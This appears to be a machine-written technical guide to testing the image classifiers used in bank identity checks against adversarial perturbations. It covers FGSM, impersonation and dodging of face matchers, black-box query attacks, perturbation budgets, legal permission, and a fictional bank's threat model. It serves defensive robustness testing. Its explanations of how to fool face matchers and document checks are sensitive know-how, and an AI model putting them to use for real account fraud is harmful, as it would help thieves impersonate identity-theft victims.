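# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers in identity verification: FGSM, PGD, black-box APIs and robust accuracy

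## Identity checks, image classifiers and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns a label or a score. Banks and other regulated firms use image classifiers in their know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixel values that makes a classifier give a wrong answer while the image looks much the same to a person. A firm that relies on these classifiers has reason to measure how often changes of a limited size cause errors. Its testers can often reach the classifier only through an API, which lets other software send images and receive the answers.

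*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi et al., 2025), the standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the wider process identity proofing. The two steps that matter most here are confirming that the identity document is genuine and confirming that the applicant is its rightful owner. NIST wrote the standard for federal agencies and their suppliers. Other organisations may adopt it voluntarily, so a private bank can use its error limits as a benchmark but has no legal duty to meet them.

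### The automated decisions in a remote account opening

A customer opening an account on her phone might photograph her driving licence and then take a selfie or a short video. Software makes at least four decisions about those images, in an order that varies between suppliers.

The document check receives photographs of the licence and returns either a verdict of genuine or fraudulent, or a score that the firm turns into one. It can make two kinds of error: letting a forged licence through (a false acceptance) or turning away a customer with a real one (a false rejection). The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested seven such products in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, five of the seven accepted more fraudulent documents than the department's threshold allowed.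 One product rejected over 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of the fraudulent ones.

The face match compares the selfie with the portrait cropped from the licence and returns a similarity score or a yes or no. The dangerous error is a false match, which admits someone carrying another person's licence. A false non-match turns away the rightful owner. Suppliers do much better at this task. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of 16 systems met all the DHS thresholds. But three had false non-match rates above 50%, and some products had trouble even before the comparison, when cropping the portrait from the document photo.

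A third model looks for presentation attacks, which are fakes shown to a real camera, such as a print, a screen or a mask. It receives the selfie frames and returns "live person" or "attack". It can let a fraudster in a mask through to the next step, or block a genuine customer by mistaking a live face for a mask. Some products ask the user to move or respond (active detection), and others only analyse the images (passive detection). Only one of the twelve passive products in the DHS test kept missed attacks within the threshold, at 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. One active product missed no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users.

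The last decision is whether the system faces an injection attack, in which false image data replaces the camera's output. The detector receives the submitted media, often with information about the device, and returns "from a real camera" or "suspect". A miss lets a forged video through, and a false alarm blocks an honest customer whose phone looks unusual. In *Identity Proofing Requirements*, a chapter of the same standard, NIST tells providers to look for virtual cameras, device emulators and jailbroken phones, and to analyse all submitted media for signs of manipulation.

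| Decision | Error that admits a fraudster | Error that turns a customer away | NIST limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | Document false acceptance | Document false rejection | 10% for each |
| Face match | False match | False non-match | 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 |
| Presentation attack detection | Missed attack | Live person rejected | Under 7% of impostor attacks accepted; no figure for live people |
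| Injection detection | Missed forgery | Genuine media flagged | No figure; providers must measure and document their misses |

An adversarial perturbation is a set of exact changes to the pixel values in an image file. Photographing a perturbed picture alters those values, so an attacker would normally have to inject the file into a live system. A tester who sends files directly to the classifier's API bypasses the controls against injection, so the result applies to the classifier and not necessarily to the whole account-opening process.

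### How a face matcher decides

The document check is an ordinary classifier, which scores every answer on a list its developers fixed before training. A face matcher cannot work that way, because new customers were not in the training data and have no class of their own. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes the usual steps. A detector finds the face, an alignment step moves the eyes, nose and mouth to standard positions, and a neural network turns the result into a list of numbers called the face template.

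Write f(x) for the template of image x. The matcher compares two templates by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

s(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁) · f(x₂) / (‖f(x₁)‖ ‖f(x₂)‖)

Templates that point the same way score 1, and templates at right angles score 0. The system treats two templates as the same person when their score exceeds the decision threshold.

Some papers use distance instead of similarity. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of how well face matchers withstand adversarial images, scales every template to length 1. The squared distance between two templates is then 2 − 2s, where s is their similarity, so a smaller distance means a higher similarity. The benchmark's threshold for ArcFace, a widely used face model, was a squared distance of 1.432, or a similarity of 0.284. For the older FaceNet, it was 1.159, or a similarity of about 0.42. A similarity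 of 0.35 would therefore count as a match with ArcFace but not with FaceNet, so readers need to know the model and the threshold to interpret a score.

Two error rates describe the matcher at a given threshold. NIST measures the false non-match rate (FNMR) by running the matcher on pairs of photos of the same person and calculating the fraction of pairs that score below the threshold. The false match rate (FMR) is the fraction of pairs of different people that score above it.

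Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 same-person comparisons and 100,000 comparisons between different people, and gets these (invented) counts:

| Threshold | Different people accepted | FMR | Same person rejected | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 0.40 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 3.0% |

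Only the middle setting meets both NIST limits. A stricter threshold makes it harder for an attacker to pass as somebody else but easier to go unrecognised. If two strangers score 0.15, an attack must raise the score by 0.15 to reach the lowest threshold and by 0.35 to reach the highest. If two photos of one customer score 0.70, an attack meant to stop them matching must lower the score by 0.40 at the lowest threshold but only 0.20 at the highest.

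The impersonation rates that Yang and colleagues published may overstate what the same attack would achieve against a firm that follows NIST's limits. Yang and colleagues set each threshold by the standard protocol of a public face benchmark, which looks for the best overall accuracy. NIST's limits allow a hundred times as many false non-matches as false matches, so the firm will probably use a stricter threshold. Getting the threshold right is hard even without an attacker. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reports that setting thresholds from FMR targets was a challenge for most systems in an earlier DHS test.

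The false match rate (FMR) also depends on the choice of impostors. In the 2025 rally, the median system made 11 times as many false matches when the impostor was demographically similar to the document's owner. One supplier reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such attempts, or 1 in 5,000, although its general FMR was below 1 in 10,000. None of those images had been altered. An impersonation test that uses similar-looking pairs starts closer to the match threshold, so its attack success rate will be higher for that reason alone.

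### What counts as an adversarial perturbation

Let x be an image with n pixel values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let C(x) be the classifier's answer, which is correct. A perturbation δ is a list of n changes, one for each value. Its L-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the size of the largest single change. The altered image x + δ is an adversarial example within the perturbation budget ε if three conditions hold:

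- ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε
- every value of x + δ still lies between 0 and 1
- C(x + δ) ≠ C(x)

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so testers write ε as a fraction of 255. With ε = 8/255, a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The norm limits the size of each change but not how many values change. A colour face crop of 112 by 112 pixels, the size Yang and colleagues used, has 37,632 values, and the attack may change all of them. The tester sets ε before the test by judging which changes leave the image's meaning intact.

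The study of these perturbations in deep networks began in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues used optimisation to alter photographs so that networks misclassified them but people could not tell them from the originals. The same altered image often fooled several networks with different designs or different training data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, whereas many researchers had blamed their extreme non-linearity. They used this idea to develop the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the model's error. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM raised one simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

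A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every term increases and no changes cancel. With n values and an average weight size of m, the sum grows by ε·m·n. For the face crop above, with ε = 8/255 and m = 0.01, that comes to about 11.8. Random noise of the same size raises some terms and lowers others. If all the weights have size 0.01, its typical effect on the sum is about 0.06, nearly 200 times smaller. A classifier that copes well with noisy photographs may therefore still fail against a deliberately computed perturbation.

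Yang and colleagues attacked 15 ordinarily trained face models and two commercial APIs, and found that the most accurate models were not substantially more robust. The FMR and FNMR that a supplier quotes are therefore a poor guide to how its system handles adversarial images.

### Dodging, impersonation and the attacker's access

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. The two are equivalent for a document check with two possible answers, where the firm's concern is a fraudulent document being classified as genuine.

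In dodging, the untargeted attack on face matching, the attacker alters one of two images of the same person so that the system no longer matches them. In impersonation, the targeted attack, the images show two different people and the attacker tries to make the system accept them as one. Yang and colleagues consider impersonation generally harder. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023), which altered a patch of the face instead of making small changes all over it, reflects the same expectation by allowing 50,000 calls to the matcher for each impersonation attempt and 10,000 for each dodging attempt.

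Impersonation is the obvious threat to account opening, since a thief with a stolen licence needs a selfie that matches its portrait. Dodging is useful when the firm also searches its existing customers for the same face under another name, which NIST permits for finding duplicates. It does not help when the selfie is compared with the licence, because a failed match ends the application.

A targeted attack that succeeds against an ordinary classifier also succeeds as an untargeted one, because the chosen wrong label replaces the right one. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, point out that this isn't true of face matchers, which judge each pair separately, so one image can match two people. If the attacker's and the victim's templates are at right angles, a template halfway between them has a similarity of about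 0.71 to each, far above any threshold in the table. Zhou and colleagues created impersonation images with earlier methods and tried them on models whose inner workings the attack had not used. Most of the images that passed as the victim still matched the attacker too. A bank's search for duplicate customers might catch such an applicant after the face match had let him through. Testers therefore have to count how often an image matches the victim separately from how often it stops matching the attacker.

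An attacker's options also depend on access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's architecture, parameters and any defences, and can calculate exactly how each pixel value affects the output. An attacker with black-box access knows none of this, but can build the perturbation on another model, called a surrogate, and hope it also works on the target, or send images to the target and learn from its outputs. Kilany and Mahfouz doubt that white-box attackers are common, since developers rarely publish their models' parameters. They add an intermediate case, in which an attacker uses white-box access once to train a generator of adversarial images and then no longer needs that access.

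Some black-box systems return the similarity score, and others return only the decision. *Geometrically Adaptive Dictionary Attack on Face Recognition* (2021) assumes the most restrictive case: the reference photo stays on the server, where the attacker can't access it, and each call returns only accept or reject. This fits a login check against a stored face, but it fits account opening less well because the applicant supplies the document photo and knows which face he has to match.

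### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal. Yang and colleagues divide by all the test pairs, including those that the matcher already got wrong before the attack. Including these errors hardly affects the rate for a good matcher, but affects it a great deal for a weak document check. One product in the DHS rally accepted 13.8% of fraudulent documents without any perturbation, so an attack that did nothing would have a 13.8% success rate. If a real attack on 1,000 forgeries raised the number accepted from 138 to 400, its success rate would be 40% of all forgeries, but only about 30% (262 of 862) of those the product had caught at first, assuming that the original 138 still pass. Both figures are legitimate as long as the tester states the denominator.

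Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget:

robust accuracy(ε) = (1/N) · (number of inputs xᵢ for which C(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every allowed δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε)

Here N is the number of test inputs and yᵢ is the correct answer for input i. Making no change is an allowed perturbation, so robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy on the same inputs. Robust accuracy counts an input only if the classifier is correct under every allowed perturbation, but an attack tries only some of them. When one attack fails on an image, another may still succeed, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

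In an early example from 2014, a network misclassified 89.4% of digits altered with FGSM. After Goodfellow and colleagues trained the same kind of network on both clean and adversarial examples, the error rate on altered digits fell to 17.9%. The resulting 82.1% accuracy was measured against a single-step attack, so the network's robust accuracy at the same perturbation budget could be anywhere from zero to 82.1%.

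## Defining the attacker and the permitted test

The same face matcher can look robust or weak depending on what the tester lets the attacker know and do. Before altering any image, the tester should record those assumptions in a threat model, a short description of who the attacker is, what he wants, what he can see and what he can change. A threat model written after the results is much less useful, because the tester can choose assumptions that make the results look reassuring or alarming. The written permission for the test should refer to the threat model.

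### What the attacker can see and what he has

In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by whether the attacker can send queries, how much the API returns, how closely the attacker's data resemble the target model's training data, and how much data the attacker has. They also note whether the attacker can use pretrained models published by others.

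An attacker without query access computes the altered image elsewhere and submits it once. Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware author who can't reach the victim's scanner. An attacker with query access sends an image, looks at the answer, adjusts the image and tries again. An applicant using a bank's app is in nearly the same position as the malware author, since the bank is unlikely to allow more than a few retries. Someone with API credentials might get thousands of calls. The threat model needs a query budget that limits the number of calls per image and takes the service's rate limits and prices into account.

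APIs also differ in what they return. Some return only a label, as in the survey's example of a face matcher that answers match or mismatch. Others return scores for the few most likely labels (top-k scores) or for every label. Suya and colleagues report that with 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks with access to every score almost always succeeded.

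In a KYC service, the applicant may see only a pass or a fail even though the bank's software receives a score. When a document check has two possible answers, returning one score normally reveals the other, because they add up to 1. A face matcher has only one similarity score. In both cases, an attacker who sees the score belongs in the full-scores category. Top-k scores matter more for a model that must identify which of several hundred document types a customer has photographed.

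The attacker's data matter because he can use them to train a surrogate. Suya and colleagues grade the data by overlap with the target model's training data (none, partial or complete) and by whether there are enough to train a useful model. For a face matcher, partial overlap is a sensible assumption, because suppliers normally keep their training photos private but may also have used public face datasets. Those datasets are large enough to train a surrogate. Images of identity documents are much scarcer, so an attacker targeting the document check probably has too few.

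An attacker may not need to train a model, since researchers have published face models such as ArcFace. Suya and colleagues measured how much pretrained models can help the Square Attack, which tries random changes to an image and keeps those that bring it closer to fooling the classifier. Alone, the Square Attack needed an average of 2,317 queries per image. The average fell to 117 when they first tried adversarial images computed on four surrogate models and used the Square Attack only where those images failed. Both versions succeeded on every image. A tester who leaves public models out of the threat model could overstate the attacker's effort many times over.

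The survey found published attacks for only half of the 24 combinations of data and access:

| Attacker's data | No queries | Label only | Top-k scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, too few to train on | Studied | Studied | One attack | Studied |
| No overlap, enough to train on | None | None | None | None |
| Partial overlap, too few | Four attacks | None | None | One attack |
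| Partial overlap, enough | None | None | None | None |
| Complete overlap, too few | Studied | Studied | None | Studied |
| Complete overlap, enough | Studied | Studied | None | Studied |

An attacker with a large public face dataset falls in the row for partial overlap and enough data, where the survey found no attacks. Suya and colleagues think that plentiful data with limited overlap may be the most relevant case in practice. An attacker who only downloads a pretrained model counts as having no data, but moves up one row if the model's training data partly overlap with the target's. The survey found a handful of attacks in that row. It covers work up to 2023, so researchers may have filled some of the gaps since.

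A tester may find no ready-made attack that matches the most likely attacker on a face matcher, and no published success rate to compare with, but can still use attacks that need less information. Suya and colleagues built a new attack for top-k scores that clearly beat the only existing one, but a label-only attack, which ignores the scores, usually did even better. A tester whose API returns scores should therefore run a label-only attack too. If every existing attack the tester tries fails, the matcher may be robust, or nobody may have developed the right attack yet.

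### A separate goal for each classifier

The threat model should state the attacker's goal for each classifier under test, because "fool the KYC system" is too vague to test. For the document check, the goal is to make a fraudulent document pass as genuine. For the face match, it is impersonation, plus dodging if the bank also searches for duplicate customers. For presentation attack detection, the goal is to make a fake pass as a live person, and for injection detection, it is to make false media pass as the camera's output. Changing pixels can only affect the part of an injection detector that analyses the media, so a detector that also checks the device needs additional tests.

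The threat model should also specify the denominator of each success rate. The attacks in the survey generally start from inputs that the classifier classifies correctly.

A selfie in a live application has to pass several of these checks at once. Suppose 60 of 100 altered selfies pass the face match and 50 pass the presentation attack check. The number that pass both could be anywhere from 10 to 50. Multiplying the two rates gives 30, but that is right only if the two results are independent. A change that helps with the face match might well make another model more likely to reject the image. To tell the bank how many selfies pass every check, the tester has to send the same images to all of them and count.

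### Control over the pixels

An L-infinity budget describes a real attacker only if he can choose the exact pixel values that reach the service.

On a web page that accepts a saved photo of a licence, the customer chooses the file, so it is reasonable to assume that an attacker can edit its pixel values directly. The service may then decompress, shrink and crop the photo before the classifier receives it. Shrinking an image by averaging neighbouring values cannot increase the largest change to any value, and often reduces it. If four neighbouring values change by +8, +8, −8 and −8, their average stays the same. The threat model should specify whether ε applies to the uploaded file or to the crop that the classifier receives.

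In an app that takes the picture itself, the customer chooses only what is in front of the camera, so controlling the pixels would normally require an injection attack. A tester who sends files straight to the API should therefore state the assumption that "the attacker controls every pixel value of the selfie that reaches the API." The threat model doesn't need to explain how the attacker would gain that control, but the resulting success rate applies only to attackers who already have it. Measuring how often fraudsters gain it requires other tests.

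Some services accept an uploaded document but require a selfie taken in the app. The threat model must specify which image the attacker alters, because assuming that the attacker controls the pixels may be reasonable for the document but less realistic for the selfie.

### Written scope and a staging copy

The written scope should list the systems and model versions, the dates, the tester's accounts, the kinds of attack, the maximum number of calls and a person who can stop the test. It should also say whether the tester may train a surrogate model on the API's outputs, because a supplier could see that as copying its model and may forbid it in the terms of service.

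Suya and colleagues discuss more ambitious uses of queries, such as reconstructing the model or its training data. One such method needed at least four million queries for models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. Reconstructing a face matcher's training data could expose real people's faces, so a robustness test should normally exclude it.

A staging copy, a separate installation for testing, keeps invented applicants out of the bank's records and altered images out of any data the supplier later uses for training. But it must have the same model version, image processing, decision threshold and output format as the live service. A copy with a lower threshold would make impersonation look easier than it is on the live system. The owner can check for such differences by sending the same unaltered images to both systems and comparing the outputs. If the copy has no rate limit,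 the tester has to enforce the query budget.

### Computer misuse law and safe harbours

A tester with a working API key may still lack permission to run the attack. Under the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control access of that kind and has no consent from somebody who is. A contract for checking customers may not count as consent to submit thousands of altered images. If the supplier runs the matcher on its own servers, the bank's signed consent may not be enough, and the tester should get the supplier's as well.

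Under the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, knowingly gaining unauthorised access to a computer carries up to two years in prison. This offence can apply to a tester abroad if the computer is in the UK. A knowingly unauthorised act carries up to ten years if the person intends it to impair a computer's operation or is reckless about whether it will, which is another reason to avoid sending a large number of queries to a live service.

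In the United States, the Department of Justice told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. According to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022), the department will also decline to prosecute most cases based only on breaches of contractual limits on access. The announcement is now in the department's web archive, so testers should check that the policy still applies. The policy covers federal prosecutions and does not stop a supplier from suing.

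The UK government has promised researchers a statutory defence through reform of the Computer Misuse Act, which it plans to include in the National Security Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* (May 2026). The defence may be of little use for robustness testing. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* cites people briefed on the plans, who said it would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would need an accreditation that only about 300 people hold, and would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw. A robustness test needs many altered images and continues after the first success, so it would still require consent.

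Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) describes a more generous law in Portugal, a 2025 decree that can protect good-faith researchers even without explicit permission. Their only purpose must be to find vulnerabilities, and they must report them immediately, avoid harmful actions and delete any data within 10 days of the fix.

A system's owner can also offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with outside security researchers, launched one for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Organisations that adopt it agree to treat such research as authorised, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work. The current terms on HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* page cover robustness testing and do not let organisations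 withdraw the protection retroactively.

The promise covers only AI systems that its adopter owns or controls, so a bank that adopts it may be unable to protect someone who tests a matcher run by its supplier. Adopting the promise also does not change the scope of the bank's testing programme, so the tester must check that the programme lists the face-match API. The supplier might not offer a similar promise. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models (large general-purpose models) gave outside evaluators comprehensive protection.

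### Face data and disclosure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation puts biometric data used to uniquely identify a person in a special category, which firms may process only under listed exceptions such as explicit consent. Face templates in a matching test will usually fall under this rule. Customers who took a selfie to open an account have not clearly agreed to let a tester alter it and send it to a supplier repeatedly.

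Volunteers who sign a consent form for the test are a safer choice than a public face dataset. A dataset can be used if its licence allows commercial security testing, but the people in it may never have agreed to such use. The tester should set a date for deleting the images, templates and logs. Making a realistic forgery may be a crime, so tests of the document check should use specimens, obvious mock-ups or forgeries that the bank lawfully holds.

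Before the test, the parties should agree who will receive the findings, how long the supplier has to fix the model and what the tester may publish. A weakness in a shared model may affect the supplier's other clients, so the parties should also agree who will tell them. The code-hosting company GitHub offers a useful precedent in its bug bounty terms. It passes a researcher's technical findings to an affected third party only after notifying the researcher and getting that party's commitment not to take legal action.

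Publication can also raise a legal problem, because the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to supply a program or data believing that someone is likely to use it for computer misuse. A public report can give the method and success rates, while the working images and code go only to the people who will fix the model.

### An example threat model

Tarnbrook Bank, which is fictional, rents a face matcher from a supplier and wants to know whether a thief with a stolen licence could pass the face match. It tests two attackers, an applicant and somebody with API credentials, because the applicant sees much less. It also limits the attacker's computing time. Suya and colleagues recommend this instead of a fixed number of steps because most of the transfer attacks they tested improved when run beyond the usual 40 steps.

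| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | The supplier's face matcher, version 4.2, on a staging copy with the live image processing and a decision threshold of 0.40 |
| Goal | Impersonation: the applicant's selfie matches the portrait on another person's licence. The tester also counts how often the selfie still matches the applicant |
| Outside the test | Dodging, the document check, presentation attack detection and injection detection |
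| Pixel control | The attacker alters only the selfie and controls every pixel value that reaches the API. This is an assumption, since the live app takes the selfie itself |
| Perturbation budget | L-infinity norm, ε = 8/255, applied to the selfie file that the API receives |
| Attacker A: an applicant | Sees pass or fail; 3 calls per pair |
| Attacker B: someone with API credentials | Sees the similarity score; 1,000 calls per pair |
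| Data and models for both | Public face datasets with partial overlap, large enough to train on; published face models |
| Computing time for both | One hour per pair on one graphics processor |
| Test images | 500 pairs of different people, drawn from 120 volunteers who have consented to this test; mock licences |
| Success | A score above 0.40, as a share of the pairs that the matcher rejects before the attack |
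| Permission | Signed by the bank and the supplier for two named weeks; at most 501,500 attack calls, plus 500 on unaltered pairs; no reconstruction of the model or its training data |
| Stopping the test | The supplier's duty engineer can halt it at any time |
| Data deletion | Images, templates and logs deleted 90 days after the final report |
| Disclosure | Full results and altered images to the bank and the supplier only; the supplier tells its other clients; success rates publishable after 90 days |

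## Choosing the perturbation budget

Tarnbrook's threat model sets ε at 8/255, as many research papers do. Researchers popularised that value on tiny photographs of animals and vehicles and did not derive it from identity checks, so a tester who borrows it should know what it permits and the reason for choosing it.

### Where 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 came from

A budget of 8/255 lets an attacker raise or lower each colour value by up to 8 levels on the 0–255 scale, about 3% of the full range. A budget of 4/255 allows 4 levels (1.6%), and 16/255 allows 16 levels (6.3%).

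The limit of 16 goes back to work on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked an ImageNet classifier with budgets from 2 to 128 levels. At the top of that range, FGSM made the pictures unrecognisable even to people. Kurakin et al. kept later experiments to 16 or less because such changes "are only perceived as a small noise (if perceived at all)", and because the attacks caused many errors within that limit.

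In 2017 Google Brain ran a competition to attack and defend ImageNet classifiers. For each batch of 100 images, the organisers drew ε at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255 (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*). If an altered image went over the limit, their software moved it back within the budget. *CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper on a follow-up contest, explains that the range of 4 to 16 was meant to keep the distortions "visually imperceptible".

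The winning attack, published in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), was a transfer attack, and later work on transfer attacks kept the competition's limit. For example, *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) justifies 16/255 only as the "competition distortion bound" and doubles it to 32/255 for targeted attacks.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) popularized the budget of 8/255 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, where they used it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. They wanted the permitted changes to capture "perceptual similarity between images" and called for better ways to define this similarity. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) later set the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers. They took these limits from earlier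 papers, which had chosen them so that the correct label should stay the same.

A perturbation budget can be set to preserve an image's correct label or to keep the change invisible, and a budget that achieves either aim on everyday photographs may not do so on identity documents. A change that leaves a cat recognisable as a cat might still smudge the fine background printing that distinguishes a genuine licence from a copy.

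### Norms, pixel scales and rounding

Some papers limit the L2 norm of the perturbation instead, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It measures the total size of the perturbation, whereas the L-infinity norm depends only on the largest change. If no value changes by more than ε, each squared change is at most ε², and n of them add up to at most nε². Taking the square root gives

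‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε√n

A 112×112 face crop has n = 37,632 values, so an L∞ budget of ε = 8/255 allows a perturbation with an L2 norm of up to ε√n ≈ 6.1. FGSM gets close to this maximum because it changes almost every value by the full ε.

| Budget | Largest L2 norm, 32×32 image | Largest L2 norm, 112×112 face crop | Largest L2 norm, 224×224 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| 8/255 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 12.2 |
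| 16/255 | 3.5 | 12.2 | 24.3 |

The same L∞ limit ε allows a perturbation with an L2 norm seven times as large on a 224×224 image as on a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image. Croce and colleagues use one ε for all their ImageNet models, even though the models take images of different sizes.

The conversion works only from L-infinity to L2. An L2 limit of 6.1 also permits an attack that turns 37 black values fully bright and leaves the other 37,595 unchanged, which is the largest possible change in the L-infinity norm. A tester should record both norms for every altered image so readers can compare the results with papers that use either one.

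Mistakes with the pixel scale are easy to make and hard to spot afterwards. Many models take colour values between −1 and 1 instead of between 0 and 1. That range is twice as wide, so a change of 8 levels becomes 16/255 instead of 8/255. Others take standardised values, calculated by subtracting an average from each colour value and dividing the result by a standard deviation. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of classifiers for financial charts, handles this properly by defining ε on the 0-to-1 scale and converting it for models with standardised inputs.

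| Scale used by the attack code | Correct entry for 8 levels | Real budget if the tester enters 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 8 | 0.03 levels, which rounding removes |
| 0 to 1 | 8/255 | 8 levels |
| −1 to 1 | 16/255 | 4 levels |
| Standardised, with a standard deviation of 0.25 | 32/255 | 2 levels |

In three of the four rows, a tester who enters 8/255 without converting it to the scale in use sets too small a budget, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is. A tester who copies 16/255 from a paper that used the −1 to 1 scale and applies it on the 0 to 1 scale doubles the budget, which makes the classifier look less robust than it is.

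Rounding can change the size of a perturbation. Attack code usually works with fractions of a pixel level, but an ordinary image file stores whole levels, so a change of less than half a level disappears when the tester saves the file. Kurakin and colleagues note that this can defeat attacks that look for the smallest possible perturbation. Rounding can also push an image over the limit. An ε of 0.03 equals 7.65 levels, so a value of 120 may rise to 127.65, which the file stores as 128, a change of 8 levels. Setting ε to a whole number of levels avoids this problem. Saving as JPEG can move values further than ε, so the tester should use a lossless format such as PNG and measure the change in the saved file.

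The perturbation may change again when the service resizes the image, because shrinking can cancel changes in opposite directions. If the service averages blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, a checkerboard of +8 and −8 levels vanishes, so the file has a perturbation of 8/255 but the model's input has none. If all four pixels in each block change by 8 levels in the same direction, the full change remains. Some resizing methods also sharpen the image, which can increase the largest change.

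The report, like the threat model, must state whether ε applies to the uploaded file or to the model's input. It should also give the largest change after rounding to 8 bits. A tester with only API access can usually measure the change only in the file. If the supplier can provide the crop that reaches the model on a staging copy, the report can give both figures.

### Whether people can see the changes

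The usual reason for choosing a small ε is to keep people from noticing the change. The most relevant evidence comes from *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal, 2021), which aimed to help people hide their photos from face recognition. It ran four query attacks on 500 pairs of photos from a public face dataset, with at most 10,000 queries per image for most of the attacks. The goal was dodging, so the attacks altered one photo of each matching pair.

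Paid online workers then judged a mixture of altered and unaltered faces. Each worker first saw an example of a heavily altered face, then labelled ten images as altered, unaltered or impossible to tell. Eleven workers labelled each image, and the majority label counted. The test of each attack used 100 images and 110 workers, and all the altered images came from successful attacks. The table gives a selection of the results, where ε limits the L2 norm of the perturbation, so an ε of 12 does not mean 12/255.

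| Attack | ε (L2) | Attack success rate | Average L2 norm | Images the majority judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 12 | 85.2% | 4.7 | 47% |
| NES | 20 | 99.8% | 5.9 | 60% |
| NES | 50 | 100% | 9.1 | 82% |
| Bandits | 20 | 99.8% | 6.7 | 54% |
| SimBA | 20 | 97.8% | 4.8 | 59% |
| Square | 12 | 85.8% | 8.5 | 71% |
| Square | 14 | 93.0% | 10.0 | 60% |
| Square | 16 | 96.0% | 11.6 | 95% |

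Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues correctly conclude that no attack succeeded every time while escaping human detection, but the Bandits attack came very close. It succeeded on 99.8% of pairs, and the workers' majority vote was correct for 54% of the images, compared with about 50% for guessing. With 100 images, chance alone can move this figure by about ten points either way, so the workers may not have been able to see the changes at all.

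Sampling error probably also explains part of the odd dip for the Square Attack at ε = 14. Even so, the L2 norm looks like a poor guide to visibility. The Square images at that setting had a larger average norm than the NES images at ε = 50, yet the workers recognised fewer of them. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues attribute the Square Attack's high visibility elsewhere partly to its using the whole budget on every image, while other attacks stop as soon as they succeed. Changes were also easier to see on brightly lit faces with a lot of visible skin, as in many selfies.

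If pixel values ran from 0 to 1 and the changes were spread evenly, the Bandits average of 6.7 would be about 9/255 per value on a 112×112 crop and about 6/255 on a 160×160 crop. Under those assumptions, the near-invisible attack was roughly as large as the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255.

A larger survey gives less support for a budget of 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people bird photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, and each person judged 50 images. Every bird appeared unaltered and with perturbations of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. People did badly at the two smallest sizes, but they identified most of the altered images as altered at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka suggest that attacks at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful.

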